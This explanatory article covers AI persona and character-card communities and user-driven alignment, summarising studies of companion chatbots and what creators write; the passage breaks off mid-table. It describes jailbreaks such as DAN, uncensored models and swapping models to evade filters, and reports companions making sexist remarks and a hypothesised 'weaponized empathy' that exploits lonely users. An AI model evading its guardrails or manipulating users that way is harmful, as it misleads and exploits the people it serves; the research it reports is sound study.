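# What Online Communities That Write AI Personas Show About User-Driven Alignment

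## Persona texts, who writes them and where they are shared

A persona text is a piece of writing that tells a language model what role, manner and values to take on. Companies write them to give their chatbots a steady character. Hobbyists write a much wider variety, including romantic leads, dungeon masters, historical figures and a train that worries about derailments. They post these texts on public websites, where strangers use them to chat with the personas. AI researchers use the word *alignment* for the work of getting a model to act on the values someone intends. Developers usually do this work and choose the values. In user-driven alignment, users try to get a model to act on their own values. Persona texts are the most readily available tool they have for this, so the communities that write and trade them are a good place to see how users use it.

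### How a model takes on a role

A language model continues text by repeatedly predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word, and adding it to the end. A thousand tokens come to roughly 750 words, according to JanitorAI's *What is JLLM?*, a glossary for newcomers to one of the largest websites of this kind. The program that runs the chat joins the persona text, the conversation so far and the user's new message into one input for the model to continue, with no separate slot for a personality. If that input describes a pirate and records a pirate talking, the most likely continuation is more pirate talk. Developers also train chat models to follow instructions, so telling the model to be a pirate helps too. Such instructions usually go into the *system prompt*, which comes before a conversation and sets how the model behaves throughout it.

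The model keeps nothing from one message to the next, so the program has to send the whole bundle again each time. The bundle also has a maximum length, the *context window*. SillyTavern's *Character Design*, part of the manual for a popular chat program, gives an example from when models were small. In a window of 2,048 tokens, a 1,000-token character takes up half the space, and the rest holds about three exchanges of chat. Windows have grown since. JanitorAI's *The Absolute Beginner's Guide to Using a Proxy with Janitor Part One*, last updated in December 2025, recommends a setting of 16,384 tokens, of which the same character would fill about 6 per cent. Storychat, another character service, explains to people writing for it that when the window fills up, the oldest chat drops out first and the character's description stays.

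### From a card to its first reply

Hobbyists usually put a persona text into a *character card*, a shareable file or form that describes a character. Chatbot Manager's *V2 AI Character Cards, Additions to V1* (2025) lists the six fields of the original format: name, description, personality, scenario, first message and example messages. Version 2 (V2) added notes that only the user sees, greetings that can vary, and instructions that the program inserts after the chat history. Luker's *Character Card Basics*, the manual of another chat program, describes V2 as a widely adopted community standard. The card is typically a .png image of the character, with the text stored inside the image file. Some programs remove that text when they save the image, so the recipient gets only the portrait. This problem is common enough that SillyTavern's *FAQ* covers it.

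The person who writes a persona text is its *creator*, and the person who chats with the result is the user, though one person is often both. The creator also writes the opening message, called the *greeting*, which both the user and the model read. Here is a card for a grumpy lighthouse keeper, with SillyTavern's rules for what the program sends and when.

| Field | In the lighthouse keeper's card | When the model receives it |
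|---|---|---|
| Name | Amos Pell | Every time |
| Description | Has kept the same remote light for thirty-one years. Bad knee. Proud of the lamp. Will not let anyone put to sea in a storm. | Every time |
| Personality | Grumpy, dry, secretly glad of company | Every time |
| Scenario | Night, a gale. The user's boat has just run aground below the tower. | Every time |
| First message | *He opens the door a hand's width.* "You're dripping on my step. In, then. Boots off." | Once, at the start of the chat |
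| Example messages | A visitor asks if he gets lonely; he answers that the gulls talk too much as it is. | Until the chat history needs the room |

A user opens the card, reads the greeting and asks whether there is any tea. The program sends the model a system prompt, the fields above and the question. In a fitting reply, Amos might jerk his chin at the stove, mutter that the tea was good at noon, and start up the stairs to see to the lamp. The lamp comes from the description, and his dry manner comes from the personality field and the example about the gulls. The stage direction copies the form of the greeting. The card doesn't mention a stove; the model added one because lighthouses in stories tend to have them. The program then adds this reply to the chat history, which it includes in the next request. SillyTavern advises creators to write a long greeting because a short one tends to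 lead to short replies for the rest of the chat.

If the user now proposes rowing home, another line of the card applies: "Will not let anyone put to sea in a storm." This line affects what Amos will go along with and has little to do with how he talks. A creator can write that kind of line as easily as one about a bad knee.

Most creators write far less than a full persona card. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) covers more than three million character pages, collected between July 2024 and January 2025 from the best-known site in the field. The site's form has fields for a short description, a greeting, a long description of up to 500 characters and a free-form "definition" of up to 32,000. Only 33 per cent of the personas had a long description and 4 per cent had a definition, so the typical persona on the site relies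 mainly on its greeting.

### Who controls the guardrails

A card contains no *guardrails*, which are measures meant to stop harmful output. The developer can train them into the model or add them as a filter around it. The same Amos Pell can therefore be prim in one place and foul-mouthed in another, depending on who runs the model.

The simplest arrangement is the *character platform*, a website that hosts user-written characters and supplies the model that plays them. The company picks the model, sets the filters and decides which characters to list. The creator controls little beyond the persona text. Platforms vary in strictness. Wei, Zhang and Tyson explain in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* that many run their own models, usually existing ones that the company has trained further to stay in character and to allow less restricted dialogue, including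 sexual dialogue. Character.AI, by contrast, filtered sexual messages. In 2023, its filter responded to them with an error notice about guidelines, according to 404 Media's *DIY Chatbots Unleash Large Language Models’ Repressed Sexuality*.

Other users want more control and use a *front end*, a program that runs character cards on whichever model the user connects. SillyTavern, for example, is free software that runs on the user's computer and contains no model. Many people connect it to a *closed model*, one available only through its developer's service, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude. The user then chooses the card, the system prompt and every other setting on their side of the connection. The guardrails the developer trained into the model still apply, and the developer keeps a record of the conversation and can close the account. According to SillyTavern's FAQ, these services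 offer the best writing, but they cost money, log everything and often refuse certain subjects.

A *jailbreak* is a text written to make a model produce what its guardrails exist to prevent. The creators whom 404 Media interviewed in 2023 already relied on jailbreaks, and one described bans as "pretty rampant". A model developer can also act against a whole site. In *How I Stopped Worrying and Learned to Love the Bots*, Jan Zoltkowski recalls that OpenAI sent him a cease-and-desist order when he launched JanitorAI in 2023. 404 Media reported that the order forced the site to host its own model.

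No developer can send such a letter about a model that someone runs on their own computer. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters (the numbers produced by training) anyone can download and alter. When it runs at home, no company has a log of its use, and it works without an internet connection. The download includes any guardrails the developer trained in, but users can choose a model with fewer of them, or an *uncensored model*, which other hobbyists have altered so that it no longer refuses requests. According to SillyTavern's FAQ, running a model at home requires a graphics card with at least 6 gigabytes of memory, and these models don't write as well as the best paid ones.

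JanitorAI supplies its own model by default, but its beginner's guide shows users how to connect an outside one through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. The guide first suggests a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The model's weights are open, but here it runs on someone else's server, and users can send it 50 messages a day for free. The guide describes one model as "softer and more agreeable" and another as able to turn "mean" if the character requires it, with a tamer Microsoft variant of the second also available. It adds that some models are less filtered than others. A user without the hardware to run a model can therefore change which guardrails apply by pasting a different model's name into a settings box.

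### What the hobby continues

People wrote characters for strangers to play with long before language models could play them. 404 Media traces the practice to the multi-user domains of the early 1990s, text-only worlds whose members wrote descriptions of themselves as fairies or goblins, which other members then used as a script. Forum role-play, in which people take turns posting as their characters, continued the practice. Persona writing also grew out of fan fiction. Lee and Joseph linked roughly one in four Character.AI characters to a specific fandom, meaning the following of a particular book, show, game or celebrity, and they chose a method that errs on the low side. They consider this a new form of fan fiction, in which one user sets the terms of a story and another develops it with the model.

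The older forms involved another person, who might judge, get bored or expect equal effort in return. A creator told 404 Media that a chatbot lets you be as lazy as you like. Mentoring has continued, with fan writers reviewing each other's drafts and card writers publishing guides, several of which SillyTavern's manual recommends. A typical guide, *pixi's practical modern botmaking*, tells beginners to write everything themselves instead of pasting in wiki articles, and not to worry about style, since the description is mainly information for the model.

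The present hobby took shape quickly. Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022, and ChatGPT followed on 30 November. Within weeks Reddit users were sharing a ChatGPT persona named DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", and posting new versions as old ones stopped working. SillyTavern began in February 2023 as an offshoot of an earlier program, TavernAI, and JanitorAI opened the same year. Large developers later took up what had been a fringe taste. Zoltkowski notes that xAI, Meta and OpenAI all decided in the second half of 2025 to open their own chatbots to erotica. By 2026 people were also writing persona files for AI agents, which are models that use tools as well as talk.

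### The communities and their size

Lee and Joseph cite a New York Times figure of more than 20 million monthly Character.AI users in October 2024. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that state attorneys general gave a bankruptcy court the same number in October 2026, which is somewhat suspect because it is a round figure that had not changed in two years. The attorneys general also count more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026), though many of those accounts may be dormant. The company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the platform had found a buyer on 2 December.

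Lee and Joseph analysed 2.1 million English greetings from around a million creators, so at least that many people had written characters on this one site by the start of 2025. Most of them write for a small audience. The median user in the collection had made two characters and had four followers, and the median character had drawn 373 interactions and one like. The researchers started with creators on the site's front page and worked outwards through the accounts those creators followed. This method probably favours better-connected users, so the true medians may be even lower.

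JanitorAI draws about as much traffic as Character.AI and is far more open to sexual role-play. In a February 2026 paper, Wei and colleagues list 102.8 million monthly visits for JanitorAI and "more than 100 million" for Character.AI. SpicyChat is next on their list of 16 platforms, with 34.4 million. These figures count visits, so someone who visits once a day is counted about thirty times a month. Chub AI gets only 10.6 million visits, but it is still important because its users can download cards as files and run them elsewhere. People who use front ends have long used it as a library.

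Many of those people use SillyTavern, a program that more than 300 contributors have helped build in three years of development. Its users run it on their own machines, so visit counters don't record them.

Jailbreak writers gather on Reddit, Discord chat servers and smaller boards. The same text turns up in several of them, so adding up memberships would count many people twice. Open-weight hobbyists meet on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can upload a model for others to download. The role-play enthusiasts there train the models themselves further, to write better dialogue or to refuse less. There are surely fewer of them than card writers, since the work takes computing power and some skill, but a great many cards can run on one uploaded model.

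The newest group runs AI agents and writes a file, usually called SOUL.md, to tell each agent who it is. ClawSouls' *Soul Spec v0.5*, a proposed standard for sharing such files, gives the example of a "Senior DevOps Engineer" with strong opinions about how to release software. It lists the tools the agent may use, including web search, alongside the personality. This group and the people who write chat characters have started to share materials. MegaNova's *Exporting Characters as SOUL.md* announces a feature that turns a chat character into a file compatible with OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents. A character such as Amos Pell could be converted this way and would then be able to use a web browser.

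## What user-driven alignment means

A creator who writes that Amos Pell "will not let anyone put to sea in a storm" decides in advance what the character will go along with. Many users instead try to correct a character during a chat, after it says something they find offensive. *User-Driven Value Alignment* (Fan, Pei and colleagues, 2025) gave this activity its name. The paper defines it as users identifying, challenging and trying to correct output that they perceive as harmful, hoping to bring the model closer to their own values. It defines a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life.

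The user decides what counts as harmful, and a failed attempt to correct the AI by arguing with it still qualifies. This definition assumes that something has already gone wrong, but card writers often act before anything has. In its wider sense, user-driven alignment includes both correcting problems and preventing them.

### What users objected to

Fan and colleagues studied AI companions, which are chatbots that people treat as friends, partners or relatives. They gathered 77 complaints from seven social media platforms, including Reddit, TikTok and the Chinese site Xiaohongshu. They then interviewed 20 people who had complained in public and tried to correct a companion. Each had used companions for at least five hours a week for more than six months. During the interviews, participants also tried to correct a biased character while thinking aloud.

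The complaints fell into six kinds: sexism and bias over LGBTQ+ identity, appearance, disability, race and wealth. Sexism was the most common, with 48 posts, and all 20 interviewees brought it up. Bias against LGBTQ+ people was second, with 30 posts. One companion threw a disabled user's crutches out of the window during an argument. Another rejected a user for being poor, then declared its love once the user typed that years had passed and they were now a billionaire. The researchers chose posts for their detail and variety, so the counts are weak evidence of how often companions talk like this.

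Interviewees had three explanations, and most held more than one. Seventeen saw the companion as a machine that repeated the prejudices of its training data or developers. All 20 described it as a baby that bad users could corrupt and good ones could raise well. Eleven compared it to a cosplayer, someone in costume playing a part.

The baby theory is about half right. The program resends the chat history with every message, so a long, gentle conversation gives the model gentle text to continue. One interviewee estimated that the character's introduction and opening lines set 80 per cent of its personality at first, but only 20 per cent after much kind talk. When the interviewee opened a new account, the discriminatory remarks came back, as we would expect if the improvement came from the chat history. Other people's chats can't corrupt a companion in this way unless the company trains the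 model on them.

The cosplayer theory fits character cards better. A card for a "domineering CEO" invites lines that show contempt for ordinary people. One interviewee said that some prejudices would be fitting, and even interesting, in a playboy they wanted to chat with. So only the user knows whether such a line is a fault or good acting in a particular chat.

### How they tried to correct it

Fan and colleagues identified seven strategies. The last column gives the interviewees' own impressions, since nobody tested the strategies against each other.

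| Strategy | What the user does | Interviewees | How well it seemed to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtrack, regenerate or rewrite | Deletes part of the chat, asks for another reply or edits the reply by hand | 11 | Briefly; the remarks tend to return |
| Low ratings | Marks the reply down, often with reasons | 9 | One rating does little, many might help |
| Reason and preach | Explains what was wrong, like a teacher or parent | 11 | Often lasts, but takes patience |
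| Gentle persuasion | Speaks kindly and appeals to the character's empathy | 6 | Often lasts, but takes patience |
| Anger | Tells the character off and seeks an apology | 7 | Sometimes works, and can leave the user upset |
| Change the settings | Rewrites the personality, backstory or sample dialogue | 8 | Makes such remarks less likely, though the old chat can bring them back |
| Step outside the story | Adds a note in brackets to redirect the character | At least 4 | A quick apology, with little lasting change |

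Only one of these, changing the settings, edits the persona text. The others leave it unchanged and act on the conversation or the company's feedback system. Deleting the offending part of a chat would often be quicker than arguing, but users who are attached to their companions don't like doing it. One woman, who had held a virtual wedding with her companion, said "backtracking means deleting memories". Two interviewees argued for hours without changing anything and were worse off afterwards.

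### What counted as a resolved conflict

Several of the same researchers later built a tool for these arguments. In *Minion*, Fan, Su and colleagues (2024) first analysed 146 complaints posted between January 2023 and August 2024, leaving out quarrels that users had enjoyed as role-play. They sorted the complaints using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic human values. The largest group, 37 posts, concerned discrimination and exclusion. Another 25 involved characters who disregarded social norms, such as one who saw nothing wrong with entering a woman's home against her wishes.

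Minion adds a help button to the chat page. When the user presses it, OpenAI's GPT-4o drafts four replies, each with a different approach, and the user can send one or write their own. The researchers turned the complaints into 40 characters on Character.AI and a similar platform, Talkie, and asked 22 people to settle conflicts with them over one week. The participants completed 274 tasks and resolved the conflict in 94.16 per cent of them.

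That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. Participants judged their own success, using four suggested criteria: the character should adjust its behaviour to the participant's values, apologise, and express respect for those values, and the participant should not have to give way on them. Nobody checked whether the character relapsed later. The instructions also set a goal for each task, such as getting a boyfriend to accept a short skirt and apologise for his remarks about it. There was no comparison group without Minion, and language models tend to flatter users anyway. The researchers decline to treat the number as a measure of effectiveness. It suggests that a persistent user can usually get a character to back down, but not that the character's values change.

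In ten of the 16 failures, the character held on to its contempt or its wish for control, whatever the participant tried. Three conversations broke down, one of them into long strings of repeated phrases. The platform blocked the character's replies in two more. In the last, the character admitted to cheating and the participant saw no point in reconciling.

Even successful tasks took work. The average task took 23.5 turns, or about 12 messages from the user, and the longest took 81 turns. Participants earned two dollars a task, while ordinary users do this work unpaid, with a companion they may love. Users have to choose their words, anticipate the next insult and decide when to give up. One participant disliked how manipulative they became in these chats, where they were "almost" deliberately controlling the companion. Fan and colleagues conclude that platforms should not hand their safety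 work to users, and that a tool like Minion can't replace a platform's own safeguards.

### Why involve users at all

*Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio et al., 2026) argues for involving users more, although all this could be taken as a reason to leave alignment to developers. According to the paper, most methods treat values as something a developer can specify before release, and treat users as passive recipients or sources of data. But what matters to people depends on the situation, and the person in it is often the only one who can see that a reply has gone wrong.

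In one study, 12 researchers who used chatbots in their work were asked to keep a diary of replies that didn't fit, and then took part in four workshops of about three hours each. One had asked for publications on movements against slavery and received mostly American material. Another, who worked with vulnerable people, had asked how to handle their distress. The chatbot advised that leaving out people in the middle of a mental health crisis would betray the approach of the researcher's study. A general rule about being helpful and harmless would probably not have caught the first problem, and recognising the second required knowledge of the field.

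Other diary entries described plain errors, including invented sources and a "bulletproof" code fix that didn't work. Participants also had trouble connecting their complaints to values. The workshops involved 12 people from the researchers' own academic networks, and they are better evidence that users notice problems than that users can say which value a problem involves.

The participants imagined ways of dealing with such replies that went beyond typing a better prompt. They proposed sliders for trading one value against another, a map of where an answer's material came from and, in one case, a "shut-the-fuck-up button". Some preferred not to use the model at all for certain work, and the researchers count that as a form of alignment too. On this view, a companion user who stops talking to a sexist character has also acted on a value. Not everyone wanted a bigger role, and one participant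 had no interest in learning prompt tricks. Arzberger and colleagues therefore want involvement to be optional, with developers still responsible for the harm their systems do. Their argument shows that users know things developers don't, but it doesn't follow that users should have to fix the problems themselves.

### How the idea differs from its neighbours

**Alignment by the developer.** A developer's choices apply to everyone who uses its model. OpenAI, for example, publishes the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a guide for training, evaluation and governance. A user who corrects an AI companion usually changes only one conversation, with a model the developer has already trained.

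**Personalisation of tone** changes only a persona's manner, as when a user makes Amos less grumpy. Deleting his line about storms is value customisation, which changes the values a model acts on. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) draws a similar line between style and values. The study used 152 people's answers to a questionnaire about their values, and 1,501 requests for advice in which two values conflicted. A model given only the person's values most relevant to the question matched that person's priorities better than a model given the full profile or one given only age, gender, politics and ethnicity. The participants filled in a questionnaire and the system did the rest, so value customisation can happen without users driving it.

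**Collective and pluralistic alignment.** Collective alignment means asking many people how a model should behave and then settling on one set of rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) gathered principles from a representative sample of American adults and trained a model on them. That model showed less bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and did equally well in general knowledge and maths. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed more than 1,000 people and changed its Model Spec in response to some of their disagreements with it.

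Pluralistic alignment tries to preserve disagreement among people. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) describes three versions. A model can present the range of views people hold, answer faithfully from a given perspective, or give each answer as often as some population would. A persona text is close to the second version, but the test of success differs because a model can suit one user perfectly and still misrepresent everyone else.

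*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries had written for an imaginary AI. The instructions were in effect short system prompts, averaging about 40 words. Truthfulness, at 49 per cent, was the only value that more than a quarter of the writers asked for. Those who asked for it disagreed about what it meant. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion and some wanted unpopular views. The writers also took opposing positions on guardrails. Any single collective setting would therefore give many of these people a model they had asked not to have.

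**Jailbreaking.** The interview study distinguishes jailbreaking from user-driven alignment by who prompts the harmful remarks. A jailbreaker induces a model to say something discriminatory, while the companion users met such remarks without asking for them. This distinction works well for sexism but less well when the user objects to the guardrail itself. In the Minion study, some users complained about filters that deleted messages or reset conversations, and they resented losing a shared history. Someone who writes a jailbreak to get round such a filter is also trying to correct behaviour that they perceive as harmful. One text can therefore be both, because "jailbreak" describes its effect on a guardrail and "user-driven alignment" describes what the user hopes to achieve. Many jailbreaks, though, are written out of curiosity or for sport and are not user-driven alignment.

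### Four things a model might be aligned to

A model that does what its user wants may still serve that user badly. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible goals for alignment, from literal instructions to moral values. Four targets are enough for persona texts.

The user's *instruction* is what they ask for, read with common sense. Without common sense, a request can be taken too literally, as when King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that. The user's *considered values* are those they would stand by if they knew the facts and had thought it over. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly distinguishes fleeting wants from durable values that people would endorse on reflection. *Welfare* is what is good for the user whether or not they want it, including health, security and relationships with other people.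 The *interests of other people* are those of anyone the conversation or its results may affect.

A person's considered values can conflict with their welfare because, as Gabriel points out following David Hume, a rational and fully informed person may still want something that harms them. A model can also use a person's values against them. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people text a chatbot for a month and then showed them what it had inferred about their values. Thirteen ended up convinced that AI can understand human values. The researchers warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot identifies what users care about but doesn't serve their welfare. For instance, a companion chatbot that has inferred that a lonely user values loyalty could appeal to that value whenever the user tries to log off.

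People other than the user need separate treatment because they have no say in the persona text. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) says there must be limits on what users can get an AI to do to others. Gabriel mentions one way to combine such limits with freedom, John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which lets people do as they like unless it harms someone else.

### Four cases

| Case | Instruction | Considered values | Welfare | Other people's interests |
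|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user corrects a sexist companion | Met, often briefly | Met | Met or missed, depending on the cost | Mostly untouched |
| A user writes a prompt against flattery | Met if the model complies | Met | Usually met | Met |
| A user builds a character that encourages disordered eating | Met | Doubtful | Missed | Missed if others can use it |
| A user installs an uncensored model | Met | Depends on the user | Left to the user | Missed as a safeguard |

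Fan and colleagues made their definition for the case of the sexist companion. When a user asks for respect and gets it, the companion has followed an instruction, and equality between the sexes is the kind of value that people stand by on reflection. The effect on the user's welfare is harder to judge, because an apology after two messages may be a relief, but three hours of argument with a chatbot are bad for almost anyone. The correction also rarely helps other users. If it exists only in one user's chat history, the next person to open the same character will get the old version. To help them, the user would have to edit a public card or give ratings that the company then acts on.

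The prompt against flattery might read, "Tell me when I'm wrong, and don't praise work that doesn't deserve it." The user writes it before any particular offence, so it counts as user-driven alignment only under the wider definition. Asking to hear about mistakes puts honesty ahead of pleasing the user, so it is more than a request about tone, such as "be less gushing." If the same user later pastes in a bad poem and begs for a compliment, the two instructions conflict. The earlier one better reflects the user's considered values, because they wrote it to guard against this mood. Candour usually serves the user's welfare too, though perhaps not at every moment for someone in despair. Other people benefit a little when a user who describes a quarrel hears that the other side may have a point.

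In the third case, the model follows the card and the user gets the character they asked for, but the character plainly doesn't serve their welfare. It may not reflect their considered values either, because an eating disorder can distort the judgement that reflection relies on. Some creators would reject the character once they were well, while others might sincerely defend it even with all the facts. If they did, the character would still fit the definition of user-driven alignment, which describes whose values someone is trying to put into a model and doesn't imply approval of those values. Publishing the card also affects strangers, including ill people and children, whose interests the creator has no right to waive. How many such characters exist and whether users should have this power are separate questions.

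An uncensored model does best on the first target because it doesn't refuse. Its effect on considered values depends on why the user wants it. A novelist who needs a convincing murderer may have thought hard about choosing one. But removing refusals doesn't give the model the user's values, and it will comply just as readily with a request the user would later regret. Installing an uncensored model is therefore at most a first step in user-driven alignment. The next is to write a persona text that specifies the values the model should act on. The user's welfare and everyone else's safety then depend on the user's judgement. Some people want to harm others, as Gabriel notes, and a stalker can download the same model as the novelist.

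## What users want from the characters they write

Whether a persona text serves its user depends first on what that user wants. Demand means the characters and behaviour that people want from a model, whether or not anyone supplies them. Nobody can observe demand directly, so researchers look at what creators write, which characters users choose to chat with and what people say they want. These often differ. A creator may write a lighthouse keeper character for their own amusement, and nobody else ever chats with it. A user may spend every evening with a jealous boyfriend character and never mention it to anyone, while the people who post on forums often have a complaint.

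### What creators write and what users choose

The best evidence on how users write and choose characters comes from *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026). Between April and August 2025, the researchers copied 5,761,412 character descriptions by 337,863 creators from Character.AI, about a third of the characters on the site. They use "description" for everything the creator typed, from the name and greeting to the long definition. They started with a list of characters that the site published, then added the other public characters by the same creators.

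They read 2,468 of these descriptions closely. The popular group combines the 1,000 English-language characters with the most interactions and the 1,000 with the most likes, for a total of 1,468 after overlap. The comparison group is 1,000 English-language characters picked at random. The median popular character had 28.8 million interactions, compared with 796 for the median random one.

| What the description contains | Popular characters | Random characters |
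|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship with the user, or a hint of one | 63% | 51% |
| A clearly non-intimate relationship | 5% | 6% |
| A power imbalance | 26% | 16% |
| An unhealthy attachment, such as jealousy or obsession | 18% | 9% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| A character from an existing fandom | 39% | 57% |
| A school setting | 20% | 14% |
| Organised crime | 8% | 3% |
| A high-stakes situation | 10% | 10% |

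Some of these labels are broad. Intimacy covers relationships from marriage to a secret crush. Violence includes shouting, slapping and shooting, but also a man's willingness to kill to protect the user. High-stakes situations include both a kidnapping and a hotel room with only one bed.

The random characters are a rough guide to what creators write, and the popular ones to what users choose. Half of the random characters are intimate and 6 per cent clearly aren't. The rest were too vague to classify, though the researchers suspect that creators meant some of those for romance too. Users choose intimate characters somewhat more often than creators write them, but the kind of relationship differs more, proportionally. Obsessive attachment is twice as common among popular characters, violence nearly twice as common, and organised crime well over twice as common. With 1,000 random characters,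 sampling error is at most about three percentage points either way, so chance doesn't explain the main gaps.

The popular group is also better evidence of which characters people chat with. Lee and Joseph found that 1.6 per cent of the characters in their own Character.AI collection accounted for over 80 per cent of all interactions.

The gaps may have causes other than taste. A character shown on the site's front page will collect interactions even if people wouldn't have searched for it, and older characters have had longer to collect them. Kieserman and colleagues define interactions as messages exchanged, so one person who talks to a mafia boss character all day can add more to the count than hundreds who try it once.

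The popular descriptions are probably also more detailed. Creators stated a gender for 88 per cent of the popular characters and 76 per cent of the random ones, and an age for 23 and 16 per cent respectively. A more detailed description gives a researcher more chances to find jealousy or violence. Detail can't fully explain the differences between the groups, though, since high-stakes situations are equally common in both and fandom characters are rarer among the popular characters.

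The random group is also an imperfect sample of what creators write. The creators in this collection had made 17 characters each on average, while the median user in Lee and Joseph's collection had made two, so it leans towards prolific writers. Both studies also leave out private characters, where people may express their most personal wishes, and both analyse only English, although about 17 per cent of the characters Lee and Joseph collected had greetings in other languages.

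### How many characters come from a fandom

Kieserman and colleagues link 57 per cent of random characters to a fandom, and Lee and Joseph's main figure is about one in four. Most of the difference comes from how they counted.

Lee and Joseph used software to pick out the names of people and works in 2.1 million greetings, along with each character's name, then used language models to match those names to fandoms and checked the results by hand. Their strict count requires either a name of at least two words or two names from the same fandom. "Simon Riley" would qualify, but "Ghost", the same Call of Duty soldier's nickname, wouldn't on its own. The strict count gives 25.5 per cent, and accepting any single matching name raises the figure to 53.8 per cent.

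The strict count misses many fandom characters. In a small check, human readers linked to a fandom 65 per cent of the greetings that had one single-word match and half of those that had none. Kieserman and colleagues had a language model read every field of the description and judge from the name and context whether the character belonged to a fandom, and their result was close to Lee and Joseph's looser count. About half of the site's characters therefore seem to come from an existing story, game or celebrity following, and one in four is a safe minimum.

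Fandom has the only large gap in the table where the share is smaller among popular characters. Kieserman and colleagues take this to mean that popular characters are more likely to be original. The gap could also arise because fans divide their attention among many versions of the same hero, so few versions become popular. The site's list also lacked some popular franchises, including Harry Potter, and the researchers may not have recovered all of them through the creators' pages.

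Borrowed characters can become very popular. Six of the ten characters with the most interactions in Lee and Joseph's collection come from anime, manga or video games. The other four are a bully named Alice, a billionaire CEO, a psychologist and the narrator of an adventure in another world. Animated series account for 39 per cent of interactions with fandom characters, and video games for 17 per cent. Real people appear too, with K-pop performers accounting for 6.6 per cent.

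### The part written for the user

A greeting often gives the user a role as well. It may tell them that they are the new assistant to a cold-hearted executive, or that their father has promised them to a prince. Lee and Joseph asked two graduate students, who didn't know the purpose of the study, to compare the user's role with the other characters' in 300 random greetings each. The students judged the user less powerful than the other characters in 42.8 per cent of cases and more powerful in 16.8 per cent. They judged the user more feminine in 33.3 per cent and less feminine in 9.7 per cent. In the rest, which made up most of the gender judgements, they saw no difference or couldn't tell.

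A comparison of the words creators use gave a similar result. Greetings tend to describe "you" as a friend, a new student or someone who is alone, and other characters as rude, cold or bullies. Among the 15 words most typical of users, only "pregnant" was clearly gendered.

The other half of the pairing is usually male. Among popular characters whose gender Kieserman and colleagues could identify, 87 per cent of descriptions included at least one man and 17 per cent included a woman. This pattern looks much more like romance fiction written for women than the common picture of the AI companion as a girlfriend for lonely men, although neither study recorded who was chatting.

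Lee and Joseph also sorted greetings by plot. The most popular romance plot was a shy crush at school, with both parties usually too awkward to say anything. Drama with boyfriends and husbands was also popular, and these men ranged from supportive to abusive. A recurring character was a boyfriend who wouldn't look up from his video game. Other greetings let the user come out as transgender, or receive comfort from a partner during an autistic meltdown. In one group, someone catches the user self-harming and then comforts them. Lee and Joseph noticed that users in such stories often receive help without asking for it.

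Human readers picked the same plot as the software in 69 per cent of cases, so these groups are more reliable for showing that a plot is common than for measuring how common it is. The greetings were also more than a year old when Lee and Joseph published their paper in conference proceedings in May 2026.

In Kieserman and colleagues' data, about 5 per cent of the 1,468 popular descriptions include a character explicitly aged 13 to 17. This doesn't support their claim that an "overwhelming majority" of characters are explicitly underage. Only 344 of the descriptions give an age, and 21 per cent of those include a character in that age range. The true share could be higher, since the school settings suggest that some characters with no stated age are also minors. Minors could use the site at the time, and many probably wanted characters of their own age.

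### Wishes inside a story

People can enjoy a story about a kidnapping without wanting to be kidnapped. Kieserman and colleagues compare the popular plots to romance novels in which a woman falls in love with her captor, and Lee and Joseph also see close parallels with romance fiction. The violence is often an obstacle to the romance. One creator describes a man who is abusive and doesn't love "you", then adds that you have found a way to make him fall in love. The appeal in that story may be winning him over.

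A character's traits don't necessarily reflect its creator's own values. The same person can want an assistant to be truthful, as many in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study did, and also want a pirate character who lies. If researchers studying user-driven alignment treated traits such as possessiveness as the creators' own values, they would wrongly conclude that many people approve of jealousy and organised crime.

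Fiction can still affect the people who take part in it. Lee and Joseph suggest studying the mental health of women who spend a lot of time with more powerful male characters, since people can become emotionally dependent on chatbots. They collected greetings but not conversations, so their data can't show whether any harm occurs. Kieserman and colleagues' study has the same limitation, and they leave open whether a violent description always leads to a violent chat.

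### What people say they want

Kieserman and colleagues read 2,078 posts from Reddit forums for Character.AI users. Some users wanted affection they had never had, or company when friends and family weren't around. Others wanted help with a story. One writer liked not knowing exactly what the character would say, because the ideas no longer all came from one person.

Users complained about both too much and too little sexual content. A small group found that characters turned romantic or sexual too readily. One user wanted a character to fall in love slowly, but the character proposed immediately after a single compliment. Others found the shift upsetting, especially during family scenes or when a character described sexual coercion.

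Far more users complained that the site's filters were too strict. The researchers judged this from reading the posts and didn't count how many made each complaint. The filters could cut off a reply halfway through, and some users said that even cuddling and kissing triggered them. Users also found the filters inconsistent, because characters could still insult people over gender or disability. Many believed that filtering had made the characters duller. Some asked each other for jailbreaks, and the researchers warn that strict limits may send users to less regulated sites.

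Young users complained about both things too. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) draws on eight months of research in Character.AI's official Discord server and analyses 4,172 posts in which members introduced themselves. Half of these members said they were aged 13 to 17 and a third gave no age, so minors made up about three quarters of those who gave one. Among members under 18, 59 per cent said they had created a character, and the true share may be higher because many skipped the question. These were unusually keen users, and nobody checked their ages.

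Blake and colleagues also read 148 posts by members who said they were under 18. They identified seven types of character from these posts and the introductions.

| Type | What it is for | Example from the server |
|---|---|---|
| Soother | Comfort and reassurance | A therapist for people moving house |
| Narrator | Running a story with a whole cast | A troupe of travelling actors |
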